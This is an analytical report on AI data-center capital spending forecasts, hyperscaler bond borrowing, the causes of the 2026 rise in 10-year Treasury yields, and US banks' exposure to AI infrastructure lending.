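A forecast depends at least as much on when it was made as on which companies it covers. The analysts' average forecast for 2027 rose 17% between June and the end of July, from $920 billion to $1.08 trillion.

Most forecasters add up estimates for each company, but Ryan Hammond of Goldman started from the whole economy. In June he calculated that capex would reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 if investment rose as much, relative to GDP, as it did in the railroad and car booms. He thought the companies' cash flow and the bond market together could fund as much as $1.4 trillion.

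Estimates also differ in how they treat leases. Amazon's $220 billion covers cash capex, while Fitzgerald also counts finance leases, which accounting rules treat much like purchases. Including them, he puts Amazon's third-quarter spending at $78.7 billion. Even careful counts leave out some data center spending. Fitzgerald says Meta's Louisiana and El Paso ventures will cost $41 billion, but Meta's capex excludes the 80%, or $32.8 billion, that its partners pay. Moody's warned in February, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), that reported lease commitments depend heavily on the companies' own judgments about the future.

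Higher hardware prices can raise the totals without adding any computing power. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment. If the other companies spend in the same proportion, a 10% rise in equipment prices would add 6.5% to their capex, or about $70 billion in 2027. Delays in finishing buildings and connecting power reduce spending, at least for a while, as they did for Microsoft.

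Goldman expects worldwide AI investment of $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). This is the largest forecast in circulation, but it covers more than these companies' spending.

### Earlier forecasts were too low

In October 2025, analysts expected Meta to spend $97 billion in 2026, according to KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). The midpoint of Meta's latest guidance is $140 billion, 44% more. PIMCO reports that analysts' average forecast for the five hyperscalers was about $480 billion at the start of 2026. By the end of January, guidance from four of them totaled $640 billion.

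Longer-term forecasts have also risen. After the companies' first-quarter results, Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of their total capex for 2025 through 2030 from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion. By mid-July the estimate was $5.8 trillion, according to 新浪网's *高盛：云巨头五年AI资本开支或达5.8万亿美元 单一债券市场难以满足融资需求* (2026). Fi-Desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026) reports that S&P once expected the five to reach $1 trillion a year only in 2029. S&P's August forecast puts them past that level in 2027, unless SpaceX accounts for more than $300 billion of the $1.3 trillion.

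This record is a reason to expect 2027 capex to exceed today's average forecast, though forecasts that were too low for a year may not be too low again. In October, the top of the four companies' combined guidance fell for the first time in 2026, though only by $5 billion. Analysts have also had time to learn from their mistakes, and they now forecast growth of almost 40% for 2027, up from 22% in June.

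### What they will borrow

Because capex estimates keep rising, Goldman Sachs forecasts borrowing as a share of capex. The hyperscalers' bond sales equaled 27% of their capex in 2025. Goldman expects 33% in 2026 and a peak of 35% in 2027, because AI spending takes between three months and two years to start bringing in money.

Goldman predicts that hyperscalers will sell a record $420 billion of bonds in 2027, according to a Reuters article published by KSL. That is 35% of $1.2 trillion. The article puts the increase from 2026 at 60%, which implies sales of about $262 billion in 2026. 中财网 gives slightly lower figures of $250 billion for 2026 and about $400 billion for 2027.

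The companies have already passed both figures for 2026. They had borrowed $194 billion in all currencies by early July, and later bond sales by Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta bring the total to about $269 billion. Borrowing $420 billion in 2027 would be an increase of about 56% from that total.

AFP's article in The Straits Times most likely mixes up capex and debt when it reports that Goldman expects technology companies' borrowing to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027. Goldman's capex forecast is $1.2 trillion, and its debt forecasts are much smaller. 华尔街见闻's *高盛：AI不缺钱，私募市场还有4.5万亿美元弹药* reports that Goldman expects $300 billion of project financing on top of the $420 billion of hyperscaler bonds, for a total of $720 billion. Goldman expects $2.4 trillion of US investment-grade bonds in 2027, according to 金融界's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高 美国投资级发行2.4万亿美元* (2026), so borrowing of $1.2 trillion would equal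 half of that.

Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman, gave a different figure in September. He expects hyperscalers and chipmakers to sell about $340 billion of bonds in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *高盛警告*. He stressed that this was not Goldman's official forecast. The two numbers are consistent if Papai counts only dollar bonds. He expects hyperscalers to borrow 70% in dollars, which would be $294 billion out of $420 billion. Adding the $50 billion to $75 billion he expects from chipmakers gives $344 billion to $369 billion.

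Papai reached his matching figure from different assumptions, so the match may be partly luck. He assumed capex of only $930 billion, but thought the companies would borrow 37.5% of it because they would sell fewer shares than in 2026. Meta's plan to sell up to $97.5 billion of shares is evidence against the assumption that share sales will fall.

### Totals for all AI-related debt

Estimates of AI-related debt in 2026 run from $300 billion to $570 billion, but they cover different borrowers and different parts of the year.

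| Source | Period | What it appears to count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papai, Goldman Sachs | January to early September | AI-related investment-grade bonds | about $300 billion |
| Michael Cembalest, JPMorgan | January to early September | the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and data center SPVs | about $320 billion |
| Goldman's credit strategists | January to early August | the whole AI industry | nearly $500 billion |
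| Morgan Stanley | full year, forecast in June | AI-related debt worldwide | nearly $570 billion |

The first two totals are close because both leave out most junk-rated borrowers, such as CoreWeave. Goldman's strategists include them and say the hyperscalers account for only 40% of their total.

Morgan Stanley's forecast is harder to reconcile with Goldman's count. Morgan Stanley had counted $236 billion of AI-related debt by the end of May, and Goldman had counted nearly $500 billion two months later. The companies did not borrow $260 billion in June and July, so Goldman must use a broader definition. On that definition, the total for 2026 will be well above $570 billion.

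Goldman's asset management arm expects more than $600 billion of AI-related debt in 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *Investors Urged To Remain Selective In 2027* (2026). That is consistent with the research department's figure of $720 billion, though it suggests more caution about how much project financing will go ahead.

Forecasts of borrowing have also been too low. Matt Tracy of Reuters reported early in 2026 that Bank of America had raised its forecast for the hyperscalers' new debt that year from $140 billion to $175 billion. By the end of October, the companies had sold more than $175 billion in dollar bonds alone. Papai expected only one more hyperscaler bond sale in the fourth quarter, and told clients that spreads on AI bonds would probably narrow for a month or two. But Microsoft and Meta sold bonds within a week of each other, and spreads widened in October.

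### What a 10% change in capex does to borrowing

If the five companies spend 10% more in 2027 than the $1.2 trillion Goldman expects, and nothing else in the calculation changes, they would have to borrow all of the extra $120 billion. This would raise their borrowing by 29%, from $420 billion to $540 billion.

| Capex in 2027 | Borrowing if it covers the whole difference | Borrowing at a fixed 35% of capex |
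|---|---|---|
| $1.08 trillion (10% less) | $300 billion | $378 billion |
| $1.20 trillion | $420 billion | $420 billion |
| $1.32 trillion (10% more) | $540 billion | $462 billion |

Goldman's fixed percentage probably makes borrowing look steadier than it is. Companies pay for most capex from operating cash flow, which doesn't rise in the same year just because they order more chips. The true figure would fall between the two columns, because the companies could also sell shares or use savings.

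The bottom of the range, $1.08 trillion, is also the average forecast that Bloomberg collected in July. If that forecast is right, and Goldman is right about everything else, the hyperscalers might borrow only $300 billion in 2027, about 12% more than they have already borrowed in 2026. Two ordinary forecasts for the same five companies can therefore imply either a modest or a huge increase in bond sales.

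Borrowing could stop growing even while capex was still rising fast. It would stay at $269 billion if the companies spent about $1.05 trillion, a third more than in 2026. This is why Zach Ablon, who runs Goldman's credit sales desk, watches for capex growth to slow. He thinks hyperscalers' spreads could narrow a lot then, even if the shares of AI equipment suppliers fell.

### When the borrowing might peak

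Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell to $62.4 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, from $209.1 billion in the previous 12 months.

Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach its low point in 2027, at about -$200 billion, and to turn positive by 2029. He thinks their need to borrow could start to fall in 2028. S&P Global Ratings has a similar timetable. It now expects the recovery to begin in 2029, rather than in 2027 or 2028 as it had earlier forecast. It also expects all six companies it examined to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027. That conflicts with Microsoft's own forecast of positive free cash flow through June 2027, perhaps because S&P calculates the figure differently.

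The $420 billion of new bonds is $220 billion more than Brill's $200 billion shortfall. If Brill assumes capex near Bloomberg's average of $1.08 trillion, Goldman's higher capex accounts for $120 billion of the difference. The other $100 billion would have to cover dividends, buybacks, maturing debt and stakes in other companies, minus any money from share sales.

On the same assumption about capex, Brill's forecast implies operating cash flow of about $880 billion in 2027. Bloomberg's average forecast has capex almost flat after that, at $1.19 trillion in 2028 and $1.15 trillion in 2029. Operating cash flow would have to grow by about 14% a year from 2027 for free cash flow to turn positive in 2029. That looks achievable for companies whose cloud businesses are growing so fast. Amazon, for example, thinks its cloud revenue can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

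If capex instead grew by 10% a year after 2027, operating cash flow would have to grow by about 22% a year to match capex by 2029. The predicted peak in borrowing therefore depends on capex leveling off as analysts expect, but they have repeatedly underestimated capex.

JPMorgan's estimate also suggests that heavy borrowing will last. 高 reports that the bank expects the investment-grade market to provide more than $2.1 trillion for data centers over the next five years, and junk bonds and loans to riskier companies to provide about $350 billion more. The investment-grade portion averages about $420 billion a year, which is how much Goldman expects the hyperscalers to sell in their record year. JPMorgan's figure covers more borrowers, so the hyperscalers' own sales could decline, with other AI bonds making up the difference.

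The glut could continue even after sales peak. Investors who are close to their limits on a company get more room to buy its bonds only when its old bonds mature or their funds grow. Papai estimates that only about $45 billion of hyperscalers' and chipmakers' bonds mature in 2027 and 2028 combined, compared with about $180 billion for banks, so almost every new AI bond adds to the total debt. If half of the $45 billion matures in 2027, his forecast implies that the group's debt will grow by about $318 billion that year. Goldman expects the whole US investment-grade market to grow by $1.15 trillion, so the group would account for 28% of that growth while selling only 14% of the new bonds.

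The three largest US banks are the biggest borrowers in the main dollar index, and each has at most $175 billion of debt in it. In early August, Goldman calculated that the hyperscalers could add $510 billion before they all reached the banks' level. They have since sold $65 billion of dollar bonds, leaving about $445 billion. At the $294 billion a year implied by Goldman's and Papai's forecasts, they would use that up around the middle of 2028, about when Brill expects their borrowing to start falling.

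Some of Goldman's clients think $510 billion is too high, because they already own a lot of technology shares and the hyperscalers' bonds have longer maturities than the banks'. If they are right, the companies will run short of room to borrow before their borrowing peaks. In its November outlook, Goldman predicted that AI-related debt would keep performing differently from the rest of the market in 2027, and it advised investors to hold a smaller share of technology debt than the index.

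## Whether AI borrowing pushed the 10-year Treasury yield above 5%

The hyperscalers pay their spread on top of the Treasury yield, and in 2026 the Treasury yield rose much more than the spread did. The 10-year yield climbed from just under 4% in late February to more than 5.3% in early October, and was still about 5% in early December. For a company selling $25 billion of 10-year bonds, the increase from February to December adds about $270 million of interest a year, nearly three times the cost of a 37-basis-point AI premium.

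Some investors think AI companies helped push up the 10-year Treasury yield, and with it their own borrowing costs, by competing with the government for lenders. They are probably right, but the effect looks small. Yields rose fastest in weeks when the hyperscalers sold no dollar bonds. The war with Iran, a strong economy and the prospect of rate increases by the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) explain more of the rise.

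### When the yield passed 5%

The government sold $42 billion of 10-year notes at a yield of 4.177% on February 11, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026). The 10-year yield had dipped to 3.97% just before the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of that month, according to ABC News' *Why bond yields are rising and why everyone should care* (2026). By August 18 it was 4.74%, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Bond Market Sell-Off Pushes Treasury Yields Higher, Raising Borrowing Costs* (2026), so some of the rise only reversed the February dip.

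The 10-year Treasury yield passed 5% in mid-September. Global Times' *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026) reports a yield of 5.04% in early trading on September 15. The first official close above 5% came about a week later, at 5.01%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Breaks 5% for the First Time This Cycle* (2026). The dates differ because, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026), the official series uses price quotes from about 3:30 each afternoon, so it misses a brief move in the morning.

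The yield peaked around October 6, when AFP reported in The Straits Times that it was above 5.3%, its highest since 2002. It fell to about 4.90% by October 29, judging by the terms of Microsoft's bond sale that day, then went back above 5% in November. On December 4 it was 5.05%, after news that US employers had unexpectedly cut 6,000 jobs (方, 2026, *美國11月就業爆冷減少6千人 公債殖利率週五全面走低*).

### What makes up a long yield

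An investor lending for 10 years can buy one 10-year Treasury or a series of short-term ones, so the 10-year yield depends on the short-term interest rates that investors expect over the decade. Those rates have to cover expected inflation and usually pay something on top, called the real rate. Investors also want extra yield, called the term premium, for the risk that conditions change while their money is tied up.

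10-year yield = expected inflation + expected real short-term rate + term premium

Each explanation for the rise should affect a different part of the yield.

| Explanation | Part of the yield it should raise |
|---|---|
| War and dearer oil | expected inflation, or the expected real rate if the Fed responds |
| A strong economy and heavy AI investment | expected real rate |
| More government or AI bonds for investors to absorb | term premium |
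| Hedge funds selling Treasuries | term premium |
| Companies hedging before a bond sale | term premium, for a short time |

Inflation-linked Treasuries, whose payments rise with consumer prices, help separate these parts. On December 3, 10-year inflation-linked Treasuries yielded 2.93% and ordinary ones 5.07%, according to 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). The difference, 2.14 percentage points, is roughly the yearly inflation investors expected.

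Expected inflation can't account for much of the 1.10-percentage-point rise in the ordinary yield since February. To explain half of it, investors would have had to expect inflation of only about 1.6% before the war, but the same measure ranged between about 2% and 3% from 2021 to 2025. Investors also expected inflation of only about 2.05% over the next two years, even though oil was expensive.

This doesn't rule out the war as a cause. If investors trust the Fed to raise rates until inflation comes down, an oil shock raises the expected real rate and leaves expected inflation almost unchanged.

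The expected real rate is much harder to separate from the term premium. The two-year Treasury yielded 4.86% on December 3. If investors expected short-term rates to stay there for 10 years, the term premium was only about 0.2 percentage points. If they expected rates to drop to 4% after two years, the average expected rate was about 4.17% and the term premium was 0.9 percentage points. The same market prices fit both cases, so any estimate of the term premium requires an assumption about where investors expect short-term rates to be many years from now.

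### The case that AI borrowing matters

Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, told AFP that an investor who might otherwise buy a Treasury "might decide to buy Microsoft." The government then has to offer a higher yield to attract another buyer. Economists call this crowding out, though they normally use the term when a government borrows so much that companies have to pay more to borrow.

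Chris Della Fave of Post Oak Group, which advises companies on raising money, thinks the effect will last. He told AFP he wouldn't expect yields to fall dramatically even if the war and the oil market calmed down. He estimates that AI accounts for 25% of corporate bond sales, up from 4% two years ago. His estimate is more than twice the hyperscalers' share, but it is consistent with AFP's figure of around $500 billion for all technology borrowing in the first nine months of 2026.

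The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, partly agrees. Asked about rising yields on September 16, he said that "the competition for capital is real" and that it partly explained the rise, according to *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026). He also cited the stronger economy and the war, but not the federal deficit, which is the explanation most bond investors give. Warsh has said that the Fed should leave budget policy to Congress, so he may have left out the deficit even if he thinks it drives yields.

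AI could also raise yields by increasing the demand for savings and reducing the supply. Fed governor Michael Barr made this argument in a speech quoted in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). Companies need a lot of capital to use the new technology, and households that expect higher wages may save less. Interest rates would rise whether companies borrowed the money or used profits they would otherwise have lent.

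### AI debt next to government debt

The federal deficit was on course to reach $2.1 trillion in 2026, according to *Treasury yields hit multi-decade highs amid surging national debt* (Revell, 2026). The deficit is roughly the amount of Treasuries the government has to sell beyond those that replace maturing ones. By early November, the five hyperscalers had sold about $198 billion of dollar bonds, equal to 9% of the deficit, and few of their older bonds were maturing. AFP's figure of $500 billion for the whole technology sector equals 24% of the deficit.

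The government sells around $40 billion of 10-year notes every month, so the hyperscalers' dollar borrowing for the year equals about five months of those sales. The 9% somewhat understates the pressure on yields, because the hyperscalers' bonds have longer maturities than much of the government's debt and so carry more interest rate risk per dollar.

Malek and Della Fave's argument is stronger if we compare how much technology borrowing and the deficit have grown. The deficit was already about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2024, when AFP says technology companies borrowed almost nothing. Since then, yearly technology borrowing has grown by more than the deficit has.

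Even so, the effect on yields is probably small. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that extra federal debt equal to 1% of GDP raises long-term interest rates by two to three basis points. If corporate debt has the same effect, $500 billion, or about 1.5% of GDP, would add three to five basis points. The 10-year yield rose by more than 130 basis points between late February and early October. By the same estimate, a full year's federal deficit would add only about 13 to 20, so it doesn't explain most of the rise either. The estimate is for lasting effects, though, and a sudden rush of bonds could raise yields more for a while.

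The AI premium is a reason to doubt that AI bonds take many buyers away from Treasuries. If the two were close substitutes, a glut of Alphabet's bonds would not widen the spread between them, but the spread did widen. According to Roytburg, the index firm MSCI similarly argues that hyperscaler bonds competed with Treasuries when investors considered them almost as safe as government debt, but now trade more like ordinary corporate bonds.

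### Hedging before a bond sale

A company can push up Treasury yields before it sells any bonds. If it plans to borrow in two weeks, it risks paying more interest if Treasury yields rise in the meantime. On $25 billion of bonds, a rise of 0.10 percentage points would cost $25 million a year.

The company can remove this risk with a Treasury lock, a contract with a bank that fixes the Treasury yield in advance. The bank would then lose money on the contract if yields rose, so it protects itself by borrowing Treasuries and selling them. If yields do rise, the bank can buy the Treasuries back for less, and the profit covers what it owes the company.

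The bank's sales push yields up, but the pressure reverses when the company sells its bonds and the bank buys the Treasuries back. Hedging can therefore explain a rise that lasts a few days or weeks, but not one that has lasted since the spring. Investors who sell Treasuries to make room for the company's new bonds have a more lasting effect, because they don't buy the Treasuries back.

Microsoft's October sale shows no sign of a large hedging effect. The 10-year yield was 5.15% around October 20, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Hits 5.15%, Tightening the Squeeze on Borrowers* (2026). It fell by about a quarter of a percentage point over the next nine days, when hedging for the sale should have pushed it up. Other news could have hidden a smaller effect.

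### Whether yields rose when hyperscalers sold bonds

Sales of long bonds can move yields. The IMF finds that since 2023, 10-year yields in six large economies have reacted more to governments' auctions of 30-year bonds. But the timing in the second half of 2026 suggests that AI borrowing was not a main cause of higher yields. If it had been, we would expect yields to have risen when the hyperscalers borrowed heavily and leveled off when they stopped, but the opposite happened.

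| Period | Dollar bonds the five hyperscalers sold | 10-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|
| Late February to August 18 | about $112 billion | 3.97% to 4.74% |
| August 18 to October 6 | none | 4.74% to above 5.3% |
| October 6 to about November 5 | $40 billion | above 5.3% to 4.84% |

The yield rose by about three basis points a week in the first period and about eight a week in the second. It then fell by more than 45 basis points in the month Microsoft and Meta returned to the market.

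Other AI companies kept borrowing through the autumn. Investors may have demanded higher Treasury yields in September because they expected more AI bonds in 2027. But if that were the reason, yields should have stayed high in late October, when Alphabet reported its cash shortfall.

Competition from the hyperscalers' long bonds should raise the 30-year Treasury yield most. But from August 18 to December 4, the 30-year yield rose by only five basis points, from 5.34% to 5.39%, while the 10-year yield rose by 31 basis points.

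Government actions complicate this comparison. In August, the Treasury bought back more of its long-dated debt than investors expected, which should have held down the 30-year yield in particular. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that yields might have risen further without the buybacks (Ruberry, 2026, *US 10-year yield hits highest level since 2007*). He also defended a separate operation to support the yen, which he said had kept Japan from selling Treasuries.

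### War, deficits and the Fed

The timing of the rise fits the war better than AI borrowing. In April, the IMF attributed the sharp rise in yields since late February to energy prices and expectations of higher inflation. PIMCO also thinks people overstate AI's effect on Treasuries, according to Roytburg. It attributes most of the rise to the war and to investors' changing view of how willing Warsh is to raise rates.

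The Fed raised its rate on September 16, to between 3.75% and 4%, its first increase since 2023. By December 2, with Brent crude at $95.75 a barrel, traders expected at least three more increases by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026).

Expectations about the Fed don't explain every move in yields. A weak jobs report in early October should have lowered yields by making rate increases less likely, but yields rose (Duprey, 2026, *Global Bond Selloff Pushes U.S. Treasury Yields to 24-Year Highs*). In late September, an auction of five-year Treasuries drew the weakest demand since 2018 (Roytburg, 2026, *Boom or bust?*). Both events suggest that the term premium was rising too. Thierry Wizman of Macquarie Group, quoted by Roytburg, blames the combination of the deficit, the war and AI bonds in a country where people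 don't save much.

Economist Robin Brooks thinks the government deficit is the main reason yields rose. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) divides the US economy into households, financial companies, other companies and the government, and compares each group's saving with its investment. In the technology boom around 2000, companies outside finance invested so much that they became net borrowers. In the first quarter of 2026 they were still net savers, while the government borrowed heavily.

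Brooks's data end in March, before free cash flow turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. Companies can also push up yields while they are still net savers. If their surplus shrank from $500 billion to $200 billion, other borrowers would have to find $300 billion elsewhere, just as if the deficit had grown by that amount. Brooks is also explaining a rise in yields over several years and in many countries. The deficit was already very large in February 2026, when the 10-year yield was below 4%, so it is a weaker explanation for the rise since then.

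Hedge funds may also have helped push yields up. They held 7% of all Treasuries at the end of 2025, and AFP reports that their share has since fallen. The Treasury market is worth nearly $32 trillion, so if their share fell by one percentage point, other investors would have to hold about $320 billion more in Treasuries. That is more than the hyperscalers borrowed in dollars all year.

Many of these holdings are part of the basis trade, which the IMF estimates at about $1 trillion. A hedge fund buys Treasuries with borrowed money and sells futures, which are contracts to deliver Treasuries later, to profit from a small difference between their prices. When it closes the trade, it sells the Treasuries but also buys back the futures. This limits the effect on yields, unless so many funds have to sell at once that the market can't absorb the sales.

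### AI spending as a cause of inflation

AI companies could raise Treasury yields even if they borrowed nothing, because their spending adds to demand for workers, electricity and equipment. The five hyperscalers' capital spending is set to grow by about $370 billion in 2026, which is more than 1% of US GDP. Much of that increase pays for imported chips, so the boost to the US economy is smaller than the total suggests.

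By October, Fed officials increasingly saw the AI boom as a lasting source of inflation (Almazora, 2026, *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote*). The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in November that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation pressure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*). If the Fed raises rates for this reason, AI will have pushed up Treasury yields even if AI bonds drew no buyers away from Treasuries. This effect is probably larger than crowding out, though it is hard to separate from the effect of high oil prices.

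Warsh expects AI to lower inflation eventually by making the economy more productive. That is compatible with what he said in September, since companies have to pay for data centers before the centers can raise productivity.

Christensen and Rudebusch tested whether AI has raised the neutral rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in four daily estimates over the three-day periods around releases of major AI models. The estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, whereas they should have risen if investors thought AI would increase the demand for savings. News about the federal budget explained only about 20% of the rise since 2020, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

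Their data end in 2025, before the war and most of the AI borrowing, and a new model gives investors different information from a $25 billion bond sale. A better model may persuade investors that the economy will grow faster and the government will collect more tax, which makes Treasuries safer. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* makes this argument and finds that a lower term premium explains about half of the fall in long yields around model releases. So AI progress may lower yields while the borrowing that pays for it raises them.

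### What happened when AI stocks fell

If AI investment was holding Treasury yields up, they should have fallen when investors lost confidence in it. *Someone is dumping $500 million in AI data center loans* (Mark, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 6.4% on November 5. At about the same time, the two-year Treasury yield dropped 12 basis points to 4.46%, and the 10-year yield slipped to 4.84%.

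24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026) links the drop to the strong jobs report of November 6. But yields rose that day, according to dpa-AFX's *Treasuries Give Back Ground Following Stronger-Than-Expected Jobs Data* (2026). The fall in share prices is the more likely cause.

The drop in yields is only weak evidence that AI had been pushing them up, because investors often buy Treasuries for safety when shares plunge. Two weeks later, the 10-year yield rose 29 basis points in a week, its largest weekly increase since April 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Holds Above 5% for 27 Days* (2026). At around the same time, the Nasdaq 100 fell 4.6% in one day.

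The yield's return above 5% seems to have had more to do with the Fed than with AI bonds. Between early November and December 3, the two-year yield rose by about 40 basis points and the 10-year by only 23. The two-year yield depends mostly on what investors expect the Fed to do, and the hyperscalers sell few bonds with maturities that short. *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (Once, 2026) attributes the move at the start of December, a week before the Fed's December 9 decision, to stronger jobs data and a rebound in shares.

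## How exposed US banks are to AI infrastructure loans

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies and funds involved in the AI buildout. The Federal Reserve published that figure on November 13, 2026, in its first close look at how the industry finances data centers, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Known losses so far are tiny relative to the banks' capital, but it is much harder to tell what banks would lose if many AI borrowers got into financial trouble in the same year.

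The nearly $1 trillion in exposure covers large technology firms, data center developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Exposure usually means the most a bank could lose if its borrowers repaid nothing, including money it has promised but not yet lent. A credit line to Microsoft therefore counts the same as an equally large loan on a half-built data center campus, though the campus loan is far more likely to default.

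Banks take on this risk in four main ways.

| What the bank does | When it loses money |
|---|---|
| Keeps a construction loan | the project fails and the building sells for less than the loan |
| Promises a loan, planning to sell most of it | other lenders will buy only at a discount |
| Gives a company a credit line | the company draws the money and then defaults |
| Lends to a private credit fund | the fund's losses exceed what its own investors put in |

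### The $38 billion that was hard to sell

For a large construction loan, one or two banks usually promise the developer the whole amount and then sell parts of the loan to other lenders, an arrangement called a syndicated loan. Suppose a bank promises $2 billion and plans to keep only $300 million. If other lenders then offer 92 cents on the dollar, the bank can sell the other $1.7 billion at a loss of $136 million, or keep the full $2 billion and bear almost seven times the risk it planned for.

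JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG faced a choice like this with $38 billion of loans for two sites that Oracle had agreed to rent. About $23 billion was for a campus in Texas and $15 billion for one in Wisconsin.

JPMorgan was already struggling to find investors in January 2026, according to Business Insider reporting cited in *Trump’s Huge AI Project Is Running Into a Major Financial Problem* (Wilkins, 2026). Dhaval Shah of S&P Global said some banks might be approaching the most they were comfortable lending to certain data center projects. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, said he was "very surprised these loans were even underwritten".

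The banks eventually placed nearly all of the debt, according to Vested Finance's *Oracle’s $38 Billion AI Debt Deal Signals the Next Phase*, an undated post written after March. Placing it took months and involved more than two dozen lenders and investors. The banks also approached insurers, infrastructure funds and investors in Asia, and some lenders were still trying to sell the last part.

The loans paid 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, plus an upfront fee of 1%, which would be $380 million on the full $38 billion. If the loans run for four years, as Project Jupiter's do, the fee adds about 0.25 points a year, bringing the total to roughly 2.75 points above SOFR. That is half of what CoreWeave agreed to pay on its August chip loan, so the lenders still treated these as fairly safe projects.

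SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026), an AI-written news summary from October, conflicts with this account and describes the $38 billion as unsold for more than six months. SnipVote is a weak source, but both accounts could be partly right. The first banks may have passed much of the debt to other banks, which then had trouble selling it to insurers and funds. The amount still unsold is not public.

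In November, the Texas and Wisconsin loans were still trading at more than 90 cents on the dollar, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026), a Chinese-language report that draws on the *Financial Times*. At those prices, the lenders' combined paper loss was less than $3.8 billion.

Another group of banks, led by Morgan Stanley, is lending $15 billion for a Google-backed campus in Hubbard, Texas, that the developer has leased to Anthropic. The banks plan to pass the risk to bond investors by replacing the loans with bonds as soon as the developer has drawn the money, according to *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026). Bond investors would then bear the risk for most of the project's life, but if they stop buying new bonds before the switch, the banks will be left with $15 billion of junk-rated debt.

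### Credit lines that companies have not used yet

The most detailed public figures on direct lending come from the Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late 2025, large banks had promised about $450 billion to software, power and semiconductor companies, which had drawn about $150 billion of it.

The Chicago Fed compares these amounts with tier 1 capital, the core capital a bank has to absorb losses, which is mostly shareholders' money. The average large bank had promised these industries loans equal to 25% of its tier 1 capital and had actually lent them 9%.

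Companies tend to draw on their credit lines when they run short of cash, so a bank's loans to these industries could nearly triple just as the borrowers became more likely to default. The Chicago Fed treats the full 25% as the most an average bank could lose on this lending, but considers that loss highly unlikely because not every borrower would default and banks would recover some of their money.

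These borrowers were only slightly weaker than the banks' business customers as a whole. About $65 billion of the promised money, or 14%, was for companies rated B or lower, compared with 13% for all business lending. Those ratings mean a substantial risk of default. But software companies accounted for $50 billion of the $65 billion. The share of software lending to companies with these low ratings rose from 14% in 2019 to 26% in 2025, and many of these companies are unprofitable and depend on investors for new money.

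The $450 billion is an imperfect measure of AI lending. It includes lending to power companies and software firms that have little to do with AI, and it leaves out property loans on data centers and loans to investment funds. It also predates nearly all the borrowing in 2026.

Figures for data center loans went out of date even faster. The Chicago Fed cites an MSCI Real Capital Analytics estimate that banks lent $14.9 billion for data centers in the year to September 2025. According to 星島日報, the Texas and Wisconsin projects and Project Jupiter together raised more than $56 billion from dozens of banks in 2025. These three projects borrowed nearly four times the earlier estimate for the whole market, though much of the money came from foreign banks. The Chicago Fed judged in February that large banks were "not materially concentrated" in data centers, but that may no longer hold for the banks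 that led these deals.

### Loans to funds that lend to AI companies

Private credit funds lend investors' money directly to companies, and many of them also borrow from banks. By the end of 2025, US banks had promised $2.6 trillion to financial companies that aren't banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*. About a quarter of that, $650 billion, was for private equity and private credit, up 17% in a year. The total depends heavily on how the Fed classifies funds, since a change in its method had just added $261 billion to this category.

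Only some of the $650 billion supports AI. All of it plus the Chicago Fed's $450 billion would come to $1.1 trillion, before counting any loans to data center developers. The Fed's total is nearly $1 trillion, so it must leave out many funds, many ordinary software and power companies, or both.

A bank that lends to a fund has more protection than the fund does. Suppose a fund owns $1 billion of data center loans and borrowed $500 million from a bank to buy them. If these loans lose 20% of their value, the fund's investors lose $200 million and the bank can still expect full repayment. The bank loses money only if the loans lose more than half their value.

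A bank that lends to a fund has less protection when the fund's investors withdraw their money. The Fed's November report found that business development companies, funds that lend mainly to smaller firms, were still limiting withdrawals and that more money was still leaving them than coming in, according to 第一财经. A fund facing withdrawals may draw on its bank credit line to pay departing investors. The bank then has more money at risk, with less investor money left to absorb losses before it does.

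Lichtenberg reports that the Fed found high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies own the riskier portions of data center debt. That is good for banks as long as they haven't lent too much to those same investors.

### Paying investors to take the first losses

A bank that can't sell its loans, or doesn't want to, can pay investors to bear the first losses on them. Bankers call this a significant risk transfer.

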